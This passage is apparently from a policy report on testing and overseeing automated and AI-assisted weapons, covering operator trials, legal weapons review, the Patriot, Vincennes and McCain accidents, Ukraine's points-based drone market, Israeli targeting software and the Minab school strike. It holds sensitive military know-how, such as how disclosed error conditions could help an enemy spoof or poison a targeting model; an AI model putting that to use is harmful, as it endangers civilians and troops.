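- spare attention, which testers can estimate from how quickly she answers routine radio calls.

The last two help to explain the first two. For example, an operator who catches every wrong target but can barely answer the radio has no spare capacity to handle harder conditions.

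The number of wrong targets in the test also matters. If operators are required to catch 90% of them and the test includes only 20, crews who catch 80% on average have about a one-in-five chance of passing. With 100 wrong targets, their chance falls below 1%. If wrong targets are as rare as they might be in service, say 2% of proposals, testers would need 5,000 proposals to include 100. At 60 proposals an hour, this takes about 83 hours, or a little over eight hours for each of ten crews. A simulator makes a test of this length affordable, and a smaller live trial can then check whether crews behave similarly outdoors.

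### Testing again after an update

Directive 3000.09 requires programmes to run regression tests after changing a weapon's software, to confirm that critical safety features still work. If the software includes a machine-learning model, these tests do not check whether the operator's knowledge of the model's behaviour is still accurate.

For example, suppose the munition's old model makes 20 mistakes on 1,000 stored images, mostly tractors at dusk. Operators have learned to look twice at anything on a farm in the evening, so they catch 16 of the mistakes and let four through. An update cuts the mistakes to 12, but nine of them are new and involve buses in the rain. If the operators catch all three remaining old mistakes but only three of the new ones, they will let six through. Although the updated model is more accurate, the whole system performs worse until someone retrains the operators.

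A full operational test after every monthly update would cost too much, so a programme could instead rerun the stored images automatically each time and have a person check every result that changed. If new kinds of mistake appeared or the display changed, several crews would do a short simulator session. A new type of target or terrain would require a new operational test. The programme should write down these conditions before the first update.

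### The cuts to the test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and to end its contractor support. He said the office duplicated other work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

DOT&E's work partly duplicates that of each service's own testers. The Army's test command, for example, surveyed soldiers about the headset alongside DOT&E. However, a service's testers belong to the organisation that wants to field the weapon, while DOT&E reports to the secretary and to Congress. Its independence is most useful when a service has already announced a fielding date.

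The effect of the cuts so far is difficult to judge. The office kept its legal duties and still produced an annual report for fiscal year 2025, in which it promised to report on the headset's successor. The Army cancelled the headset's last assessment a month before the cuts, so the cuts do not explain that decision. If a smaller staff misses a fault, the office will issue a favourable report or none, and the fault may not appear until a unit has used the weapon for some time. The number of tests that staff attend in person, compared with the number they now review on paper, would be a better early indicator than the reports. The need for testers is likely to grow, since Project Agincourt and the software pathway both call for more frequent releases.

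### What a weapons lawyer has to see

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires member states to conduct a legal review before adopting a new weapon, to determine whether the laws of war would prohibit its use. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its own policy requires legal reviews. For the loitering munition, the reviewer would need roughly the following.

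| What she has to decide | Records she needs |
|---|---|
| Can a unit direct the munition at a particular military target? | Error rates for each kind of object, light, weather and terrain |
| Can the unit limit the harm? | Data on the warhead, and tests of the limits on time and area, including after the link fails |
| Do the tests match the planned use? | The plan for using it, the training course and the results of trials with operators |
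| Is this still the weapon she reviewed? | The software version, a list of later changes and the results of retesting |

Summary figures are not enough, because they can hide high error rates in particular conditions. A model that makes 20 mistakes on 1,000 images has an error rate of 2%. But if 900 of the images show daylight and 100 show dusk, with ten mistakes in each group, the rate is about 1% by day and 10% at dusk. A lawyer who sees only the average could approve evening missions that she would otherwise have restricted. She also needs to question the engineers and ask for another test, which is hard to do within a deadline like the ten days for counter-drone weapons.

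An explanation of the model's reasoning would not replace test records. Marijan notes in *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2025) that methods for explaining a neural network produce approximations, which some scholars call an "ersatz understanding" of the model. Test results at least show what the weapon did, and a lawyer can read them without knowing how to interpret a neural network.

### Reasons for secrecy

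Marijan distinguishes "internal transparency", which gives a military's own operators some understanding of a system, from "external transparency", which lets outsiders examine it. Armed forces are much more willing to provide internal transparency, and they share detailed information cautiously even with allies. They have good reason to be cautious, because such details can show an enemy how to poison training data or interfere with a system. For example, if an army disclosed that a munition made more errors at dusk, an enemy could move its launchers then and disguise them as tractors.

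Companies also have reasons to withhold information. A firm that has spent its own money on a recognition model may lose its advantage if a rival sees the training data or the design, and fewer firms will be willing to invest if a government hands these over. Firms can also find it hard to know what a customer's hired evaluators will do with the information, since some of them work for competitors.

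Military secrecy is a reason to withhold error rates from the public, but not from lawyers and testers with security clearances. Commercial secrecy can restrict even them if the contract lets the government use the software but not inspect it. The government has the most leverage before it signs, when it could require the supplier to deliver full test results and let government testers run their own images through the model, perhaps on the supplier's premises. The testers would learn how the munition behaves without receiving its design. But without access to the training data, they may not realise that it lacks, for example, images of tractors at dusk. The contract should therefore at least give cleared government staff a description of what the data covers and a right to examine the data after a serious failure.

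Marijan warns that off-the-shelf commercial technology may reach armed forces without adequate testing for military use. The supplier may have no records of how it performs under jamming or against decoys, so a right to see such records would be of little use, and the buyer would have to run those tests itself.

The headset auditors reviewed soldiers' answers to 56 survey questions, but the published audit redacts the results because the department treats them as sensitive, though not classified. It says only that the feedback was both positive and negative. Concealing how well the headset works in the dark makes sense, but it is harder to see what an enemy would gain from knowing the share of soldiers who would recommend it. Congress was deciding at the time whether to release $350 million for the purchase.

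The public can know whether anyone is checking the munition's error rates without seeing the rates themselves. Marijan notes that some nuclear states have disclosed how many delivery systems they have and roughly how many warheads. A state would reveal much less by publishing how many autonomous weapons officials reviewed each year, how many they sent back, and how many updates went to units without a new test with operators.

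## Accident investigations of automated systems

After a fatal accident, investigators can compare a system's recordings with the crew's memories and trace a fault back through training and design to the original requirements. They often learn more than testers do about how people use a system in practice. The accidents described here involve two air-defence systems and a warship's steering controls. None of the software used machine learning, but its operators had familiar problems: too little time, unclear displays and automation they did not fully understand.

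### Patriot and the British Tornado

The US Army fielded Patriot in 1984, mainly to shoot down aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because the missiles left too little time for a person to control each step.

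When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defence, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base, killing both airmen. The crew's radar had displayed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Patriot had also sent it an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, states that the crew had about a minute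 to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference matters to a designer because a 20-second check would fit into only one of them.

The table sorts the British board's main findings by where the fault lay.

| Source of the fault | Finding |
|---|---|
| Requirements | The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from around the world, not just the ones Iraq had, and a descending Tornado met them |
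| Interface | The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, which the cockpit did not show |
| Training | The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice with false alarms |
| Command | The rules of engagement did not protect friendly aircraft well enough, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and planners routed aircraft without considering where the Patriots were |

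The board did not list Patriot's display as a contributory factor, but a more transparent one might have helped. Coalition aircraft used two kinds of IFF code, and the battery had not loaded one of them. A missing reply could therefore mean an enemy, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, or a friendly aircraft that would have answered the code Patriot could not send. A message such as "second code not checked" would have shown the crew that a missing reply was weaker evidence of an enemy than it seemed. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A display could have shown how close the track was to no longer meeting the criteria for its classification.

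*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew that shot down the jet had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. If so, retraining the crew to follow those rules would not have prevented the shootdown.

### The order that fired at an F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before each launch. Hawley says they had units put their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

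On 2 April, a Patriot battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how the way militaries buy and develop software contributes to accidents, explains that several Patriot radars following the same aircraft at close quarters could create such "ghost tracks". Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made the crews and their headquarters "increasingly confident". If the radars were interfering with each other, the second report was not independent confirmation of the first.

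Accounts of the final order differ. According to Central Command, the headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the officer in charge there said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that the batteries should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker was looking for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

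If Hawley's account is correct, the interface had a serious fault, because the same command meant "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in the other. A requirement that readying a launcher must never start an attack without a separate confirmation could have prevented this. Operators might well have discovered the problem by trying the standby procedure in a simulator, but commanders had introduced the procedure at most ten days earlier, in the middle of a war. The Army would have needed to test the new procedure as carefully as it tests new software.

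### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board found three broader shortfalls. The encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation were better suited to heavy missile attacks than to this war, in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles.

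The wording of a reliability requirement matters because the same number of errors can produce very different error rates. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, which a programme could present as an error rate of 0.005%. But American units made only 11 engagements, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two errors would have made up about 0.2% of its engagements. Under a requirement that specifies only the error rate per flight, automatic fire would count as equally safe in both cases.

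Such a rare error is also hard to test for. To be 95% confident that Patriot would shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,000, testers would need about 60,000 flights without a mistake, more than the coalition flew in the campaign. Simulation can supply that many flights, but it can expose these errors only if its designers think to include radars that interfere with each other and transponders that fail without warning.

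### How the crew's new job escaped notice

MANPRINT, the Army's human-systems integration programme, had covered Patriot since the mid-1980s. After the shootdowns, the Army official responsible for Patriot requirements asked how specialists had missed these problems in 20 years of work. Hawley and his colleagues reviewed the old assessments and test reports to find out.

They found that the specialists had mostly examined controls, symbols and displays, and had given questionnaires to panels of experienced users. These methods worked reasonably well for early Patriot, whose operators did much of the work themselves. As the Army added automation, the operators gradually came to supervise a machine that did most of the work, but the specialists kept assessing Patriot as a manual system. None of the documents discussed whether a crew could supervise the automation effectively.

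Hawley calls the underlying fault "undisciplined automation". Designers automated what they could and left the crew to handle whatever remained. Little of the design work or testing addressed what those tasks were, whether people could do them or what training they would need. Tests had shown that the software sometimes confused aircraft with missiles. The Army assumed that operators would catch such errors but never tested whether they could. When tests did reveal problems with human performance, officials tended to label them training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed.

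The Army had therefore consulted users for two decades without asking them about their most important new task. Questionnaires could not make up for this because, as Hawley puts it, operators unfamiliar with new functions often "don't know what they don't know". For example, an operator can say a symbol is easy to read without knowing that the software behind it is sometimes wrong.

In other cases, the Army learned about a fault and fielded the equipment anyway. In an interview for *Machine Failing*, Hawley recalled user tests of an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface unchanged because it had already spent the money.

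Patriot's software developers also knew too little about how crews used the system. In 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error that grew the longer the system ran had kept Patriot from tracking the missile accurately. According to Ding, specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. A visit to a battery in the field could have corrected that belief. The requirement would then have stated how many days the system had to run without a restart, and testers could have checked it by running the computer for that long.

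### What later versions of Patriot changed

The first change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

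The Army then developed new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to address many of the faults. It also tried moving decisions to fire from a two-person crew in a van to a larger team at battalion headquarters, similar to the team in a warship's combat information centre. In the 2006 operational test, however, Hawley and his colleagues still saw what he called "all-too-frequent" mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and conditions likely to cause them. The test unit had completed its training without reaching the required standard, so it was hard to separate the software's faults from the crews' inexperience. The Army's evaluators concluded that current training did not fully prepare operators for the demands of the new version.

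The request to release the software largely ignored these problems. According to Hawley, one reason was that although a programme manager has to submit a plan for repairing faulty equipment before release, the independent evaluator had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training. The crews' problems could therefore remain unsolved even when the evaluator had documented them.

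A user test of a later version of Patriot, Post-Deployment Build 7, ended in January 2013, according to DOT&E. By 2017, Hawley reported that the Army had accepted that Patriot can be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But training was not much longer than before, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Air Force also kept its authority over Patriot's shots. The changes in the organisation around Patriot were therefore clearer than any improvement in its crews' ability to supervise it.

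### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The US Navy's Aegis system tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them, matches them with weapons and can automate much of the firing sequence. RCA, an American electronics company, won the main contract in 1969. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier systems of this kind in the Vietnam War, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. In an interview for *Machine Failing*, he recalled screaming at his boss about this. The crew did not get the indicator. Jaffe also said that the Navy responded to the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

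On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The captain decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

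The Navy's investigation and the congressional hearings that followed concentrated on human error and stress. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread evidence to fit it. Later researchers put more weight on overload and the displays. Ding describes three ways in which the screens could have misled the crew:

- Without an indicator, an operator had to compare altitudes from different moments, in her head or on paper, to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.
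- Someone may have mistaken the range for the altitude. The range falls as an aircraft approaches, so this error would make a climbing aircraft seem to dive.
- Aegis may have changed the airliner's track number without alerting anyone and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. A crew member who looked up the old number would then have seen a real descent by the wrong aircraft.

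Stress makes mental arithmetic harder and misreading a column more likely, but even a calm operator would have got the wrong answer from a reassigned track number. The track-number explanation also better explains why several people reported the same descent, although Ding treats it as possible rather than proven.

Stress is a poor excuse for the display, because a warship's crew will be under stress whenever they have to decide whether to shoot, and the requirements should cover that context of use. An arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending and an alert when its track number changed would have been small additions. They might not have saved the airliner, though, because fighters also climb, and a captain who expected an attack could still have fired. The Navy could separate the effects of the display and the expectation of attack by giving simulator crews either the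 old display or one with an arrow, telling half of each group to expect an attack, and counting how often they fired at an airliner.

Training and command also had weaknesses. According to a Newsweek investigation that Ding cites, the officer who was supposed to direct the ship's weapons from the system's data was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. The ship's position also mattered, and a better display would not have changed the decision to enter Iranian waters during a fight with speedboats.

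Better technology has not ended such mistakes. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* points to several causes, some systemic, and to extra stress on the crew and equipment from a volley of drones and missiles that came earlier than expected.

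### USS John S. McCain

The crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain lost track of what an automated control system was doing before the ship collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017. The ship's touch screens let sailors steer, set the speed of each propeller and move these functions from one console to another.

Shortly before dawn, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, and ordered another sailor to take over the throttles. While transferring them, the crew accidentally transferred the steering too. The helmsman found that his wheel no longer worked and reported that the ship had lost steering, although the steering was working from the console beside him. The crew then tried to slow down but at first slowed only the left propeller, which turned the ship further into the tanker's path. The collision happened about three minutes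 after the accidental transfer and killed ten sailors.

The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It also found that the design of the touch screens made the crew's errors more likely. The steering was in a backup mode that let one console take control without confirmation at the other. Some of the sailors on watch had come from a ship with different controls and had little training on the ones they were using.

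The Navy at first blamed the crew. Its later review, which Ding quotes, criticised designers for adding automation without considering how it would affect people trained on older equipment. The Navy also surveyed its crews, who strongly preferred physical throttles, and in 2019 it announced that it would reinstall them on destroyers with touch screens.

Physical throttles provide transparency without any explanation on a screen, because a sailor can see and feel that one lever is forward and the other is back. Such throttles would not have prevented the accidental transfer of steering. That problem needed a separate remedy, such as a large label on every console showing which console controlled steering, or a requirement that the receiving sailor confirm each function.

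### Where users and transparency would have helped

The table lists the changes that seem most likely to have helped, but none of the inquiries could test these judgements.

| Accident | A requirement users could have improved | Information the crew lacked | Causes that would have remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Practice with false alarms as part of acceptance | Which IFF codes Patriot had tried | The broken transponder, missing radios and poor flight routes |
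| F/A-18 | Separate commands for "ready" and "fire" | That a ready launcher would fire at once | The false missile track |
| Iran Air | A climb or descent arrow | That a track number had changed | The ship's position and the expectation of attack |
| McCain | Confirmation of each transferred function | Which console was steering | Weak training and oversight |

The case for earlier user involvement is strongest for the McCain. Handing over throttles is a routine task, and a dozen crews trying it at speed in a simulator would probably have made the same mistake within a few days. The case is next strongest for the Vincennes, because Jaffe had already asked for the missing indicator based on his experience on earlier ships. Very few others on the project had such experience, and the Navy's brief review gave other users little chance to support him.

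Users would have been less likely to anticipate the radar interference that led to the F/A-18 shootdown. It required several radars close together, and few operators would have seen its effects. Transparency might even have made the crew more willing to fire. Patriot could truthfully have displayed "ballistic trajectory, second battery agrees", which would have given its operators two reasons to believe in a missile that did not exist. The system could have warned them only if its engineers had anticipated the interference and given it a way to detect the signs.

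Some failures lay outside the design of the weapon. A battery whose radios have not arrived needs either the radios or a rule that limits what it may shoot at until it gets them. Such a rule can be written as a system requirement. For example, when Patriot loses contact with headquarters, it could require stronger evidence before classifying an aircraft as a missile. But this would make the crew more vulnerable to a real anti-radiation missile, so somebody with authority over both the aircraft and the battery would have to decide how much extra risk the crew should take.

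### Hindsight and the successes that nobody investigates

Once investigators know that an aircraft was friendly, the evidence for this looks clearer to them than it did to the crew. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because it believed he had enough information to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew even knew they had hit an F/A-18. Central Command decided against disciplinary action. The same bias can affect criticism of designers. An engineer in 1975 had hundreds of features to consider and did not know which omission would later matter.

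Warnings given before an accident are better evidence than explanations given after it. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automated air defence, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, GAO) finished its interviews for a critical report on Aegis testing in March 1988, four months before Vincennes fired. According to Ding, the GAO found that crews could guess the direction, timing and type of the test threats, partly because other aircraft left the area just before each one. Jaffe's warning is weaker evidence because his account of it comes from an interview decades later.

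Even genuine warnings can mislead if people remember only those that came true. Suppose 50 engineers on a programme each warn of a different danger, and one of the dangers causes an accident. Investigators will find a warning that someone ignored, but acting on all 50 might have delayed the system for years. A fair assessment would also count the warnings that did not come true.

A similar problem weakens Ding's broader argument that these accidents stem from the "waterfall" method, in which a contractor completes the requirements, design and software in turn and leaves most testing with users until the end. Ding shows convincingly how this method could have contributed. However, the military typically developed software this way, so most accidents would involve such software even if the method did no harm. Ding contrasts these accidents with the iteratively developed software that the Air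 Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, but one case cannot show how often each method leads to accidents. That would require comparing accident rates between similar systems.

The people who conduct inquiries also influence what they find. The Navy's 153-page report on Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times, but Ding found no mention of RCA. Military officers usually staff such boards and may be reluctant to criticise senior procurement officials. Hawley criticises his own profession's work on Patriot, which makes his account more credible, but he also has a reason to emphasise the dangers he had warned about.

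Investigators rarely examine successful engagements in as much detail as accidents. The Defense Science Board did review Patriot's nine engagements of ballistic missiles and judged eight successes and the ninth a probable one. The Army had trained those crews, too, to engage early and trust the system. If they also fired without checking, the habit that led to three airmen's deaths may have helped stop nine missiles. Suppose an extra check would have prevented both shootdowns, saving three lives, but let one missile through. That missile could have killed many more people, as the Scud that hit the Dhahran barracks did. Investigators who looked only at shootdowns would recommend the check without considering this risk.

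Investigators can learn even more from close calls, because they show the same errors without the deaths. Hawley mentions several reports from the 1991 war that Patriot had nearly fired on friendly aircraft, but the Army was pleased with the system after the war and increasingly relied on its automatic mode. An armed force could instead pick 20 engagements at random after each campaign, including successes and attacks that crews called off, and have investigators reconstruct what the operators saw before learning how each engagement ended.

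## Evidence from Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

No government is known to have reconstructed a random sample of engagements from the wars in Ukraine, Gaza or Iran, so outsiders must rely on whatever evidence each war has produced. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence publishes figures on the drones its units buy. Israeli officers have spoken anonymously to a journalist about targeting software, and American officials have described an unreleased inquiry into a strike on an Iranian school. The Ukrainian evidence is most useful for understanding who shapes the equipment, while the Israeli and American accounts are most useful for understanding how much judgment people exercised before approving an attack.

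### How Ukrainian units choose their drones

Brave1, a Ukrainian state programme, began by giving grants to companies that develop military technology. It now also helps prepare technical requirements and tests products in combat, according to Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinští velitelé objednali za bojové body techniku za 21 miliard*. Since August 2025, units have been able to buy equipment on its website, Brave1 Market, with "e-Points" earned for verified strikes, reconnaissance, deliveries and evacuations. Censor.NET's *Through Brave1 Market, military ordered over 500 thousand drones for combat points* reports that units order directly from manufacturers, and a second state system, DOT-Chain Defence, handles payment and delivery.

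Ukrainian units ordered more than 590,000 drones through Brave1 Market in the first nine months of 2026, according to Censor.NET's *Military has ordered over 590,000 UAVs through Brave1 Market* (2026). They ordered interceptors most often, followed by small attack drones that a pilot flies using an onboard camera, but spent the most money on bombers. DOT-Chain Defence has delivered more than 1.5 million drones and other items since July 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine's army receives over 1.5 mln drones and other assets*. The two totals probably overlap. Items in stock arrive in eight days on average and pre-orders in about six weeks, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Какое оружие Силы обороны чаще всего получают через DOT-Chain Defence*.

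Manufacturers get feedback from orders and from customers, who can contact them to agree terms. In January 2026 the ministry added a "Manufacturer's Cabinet" that shows companies how their products perform in combat, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Military has already ordered 240,000 drones for combat points through Brave1 Market*. Delo.ua's *Військові зможуть замовляти дрони під конкретні завдання через Brave1 Market* reports that units can also order drones made for a particular task and specify features such as the type of link, the camera and the payload. For now, units have to pay for these drones from their own funds.

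This gives users more power than any of the American procedures in earlier sections, because a unit that dislikes a drone can buy a competitor's the following week. However, according to Centrum.cz, commanders make the choice, and they may care less than their operators about a confusing screen. Units can also choose only among existing products, so switching suppliers will not remove a weakness that every drone in the catalogue shares.

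### What the points reward

The statistics manufacturers see include their product's rank, the number of missions it has completed and the units that use it most. The number of completed missions can mislead without the number of attempts. If one drone hits 900 targets in 3,000 launches and another hits 500 in 1,000, the first has more hits but a lower success rate, 30% compared with 50%.

The ministry's announcements describe successful missions but do not mention any count of mistaken attacks. Units may still report mistakes to manufacturers privately, and military investigators may keep separate records. But a crew that suspects it has hit a civilian van has no obvious reason to submit the video for points. The rankings may therefore add to the bias described earlier, in which developers hear less about wrong targets than about missed ones.

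Ukraine also uses the verified videos to train AI models, as Censor.NET reported in *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026). Suppose a crew inspects 100 vehicles, attacks 60 and spares 40 because they look civilian. A dataset of verified strikes would contain only the 60, although the 40 are the best examples of vehicles a targeting model should not select. Ukraine would also need to save footage of the 40, with the crew's reason for holding fire.

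Points may influence what units do as well as what they buy. In late 2025 the ministry raised the reward for killing or severely wounding enemy soldiers, and in March 2026 it announced a record of more than 35,300 such casualties. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, attributed the record to the change, although a larger supply of drones could also explain the increase. If he is right, the ministry could offer points for reporting a confirmed mistake or a justified refusal. It would have to verify these reports as carefully as it verifies strikes, or units would soon start inventing refusals to earn points.

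Other governments should settle this before they copy the system. Interfax-Ukraine reports that NATO, France and the United States have announced similar marketplaces. Under Project Agincourt, the Pentagon is also meant to use combat results to decide which systems to expand.

### Guidance for the last few hundred metres

Order figures show which drones the units chose but not which autonomous functions they asked for. The function with the clearest military rationale is terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight. Jamming is often strongest near the target, and hills and buildings block the radio signal as a drone descends, so a pilot can lose control just before impact. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites press reports that Ukraine uses loitering munitions that attack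 without human approval at this stage.

How much judgement the pilot exercises depends on when she picks the target and how well she can see it. A drone that locks on at 500 metres and flies at 25 metres a second takes 20 seconds to reach the target. Little is likely to change in that time if she clearly saw a tank, but a van's passengers may get out and turn out to be civilians, and she cannot abort without a link to the drone.

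Users need to hit the target despite jamming, and autonomy is only one way to do that. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, whose signal jammers cannot block. The pilot can see the video feed and abort the strike until impact, although the cable adds weight and limits the drone's range. A requirement that specified "terminal guidance" would rule out cable-controlled drones before anyone had compared them with autonomous ones.

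### Israeli target-generation systems

The best-known account of Israeli targeting software is *"Lavender"* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. It is based on testimony from six unnamed intelligence officers. They described a program, also called Lavender, that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. According to the officers, the army had approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred results and found about 90% correct.

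If the officer's description is accurate, his check could have caught very few of the remaining errors. When a program mistakes a male teacher for a militant, confirming that he is a man does not reveal the mistake. But the check was quick. One person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour each.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, and described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's additional restrictions.

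The two accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but both could be right about the checks. Even if the army orders an independent examination, an officer with dozens of names to clear that day can finish it in 20 seconds. The six officers cannot show how typical this was, and because they are anonymous, outsiders cannot find out what each was in a position to see. They had good reason to stay anonymous, since they were disclosing secret methods during a war. The military's statement comes from a named institution, but it describes the rules rather than how people followed them. Neither side has published computer logs, which could settle much of this if they recorded when an officer opened each file, when she approved it and how many she rejected.

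The military has been more open about another system, the Gospel, which helps to find buildings and other sites to attack. In 2023 it said that the Gospel produces recommendations for an analyst, and that the goal is for the machine's recommendation to match the person's identification completely. A match is good evidence that both are right only if the analyst decided first, because an analyst who has already seen the recommendation may have followed it. A requirement could make analysts record their own identification before they see the recommendation, and testers could then compare the two.

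Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, cites reporting on Lavender and the Gospel, and accounts from Ukraine and the United States, to argue that decision-support systems risk turning staff into cogs. Bode accepts that most public reports cover only a few cases but treats these as representative. They may not be, because journalists have more reason to pursue a system that alarms its users than one that doesn't.

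### AI in the American strikes on Iran

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. There appears to be no public count of how many of these targets AI proposed, so the total does not measure AI's contribution.

AI had a part in choosing targets in Iran. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs for planners and commanders. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) cites a March Washington Post report that the military used Maven to generate and rank targets. People involved in a Pentagon review told Bloomberg that preparing target lists had taken staff hours in past conflicts, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles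 Times, 2026). NDTV adds that Anthropic's tools were available for the Iran operations but does not explain what they did.

According to the same NDTV report, the Pentagon says that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, also said that humans make the final decision on what to attack and when. Both statements could be true of a commander who approves a list that software compiled ten minutes earlier, because they describe who had the authority to decide but not what information that person could see or how long they had to review it.

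### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that the walls and entrances separating it from the base were complete by 2017, and that there were play markings on the ground in 2018.

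Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's internal inquiry had linked the strike to AI. They blamed several failures, most of which could have happened without AI.

| What the officials described | Part that AI played |
|---|---|
| An analyst noticed changes to the site by 2019, but logged them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database | None reported |
| The database still listed a Revolutionary Guard facility, which went into Maven and became a recommended first-day target | Maven processed the wrong label |
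| Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence | The officials called this over-reliance |
| The administration's demand for a massive first strike left less time to finalise targets | Maven made faster planning possible |
| Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site | None reported |

No public reporting shows that AI chose the school by itself. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. It found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The verification finding, as reported, does not mention AI.

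Users expected Maven to flag old data, which the supplier says was not its function. This is the most useful detail for a requirements writer. An exercise with a few outdated targets hidden in the list could have revealed the gap before the war. After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter, who said the tools had already caught some anomalies. NDTV reports that several targeting experts want more automation of this kind, such as a check against Google Maps. More AI might therefore have helped if someone had asked for a function that checks for old data.

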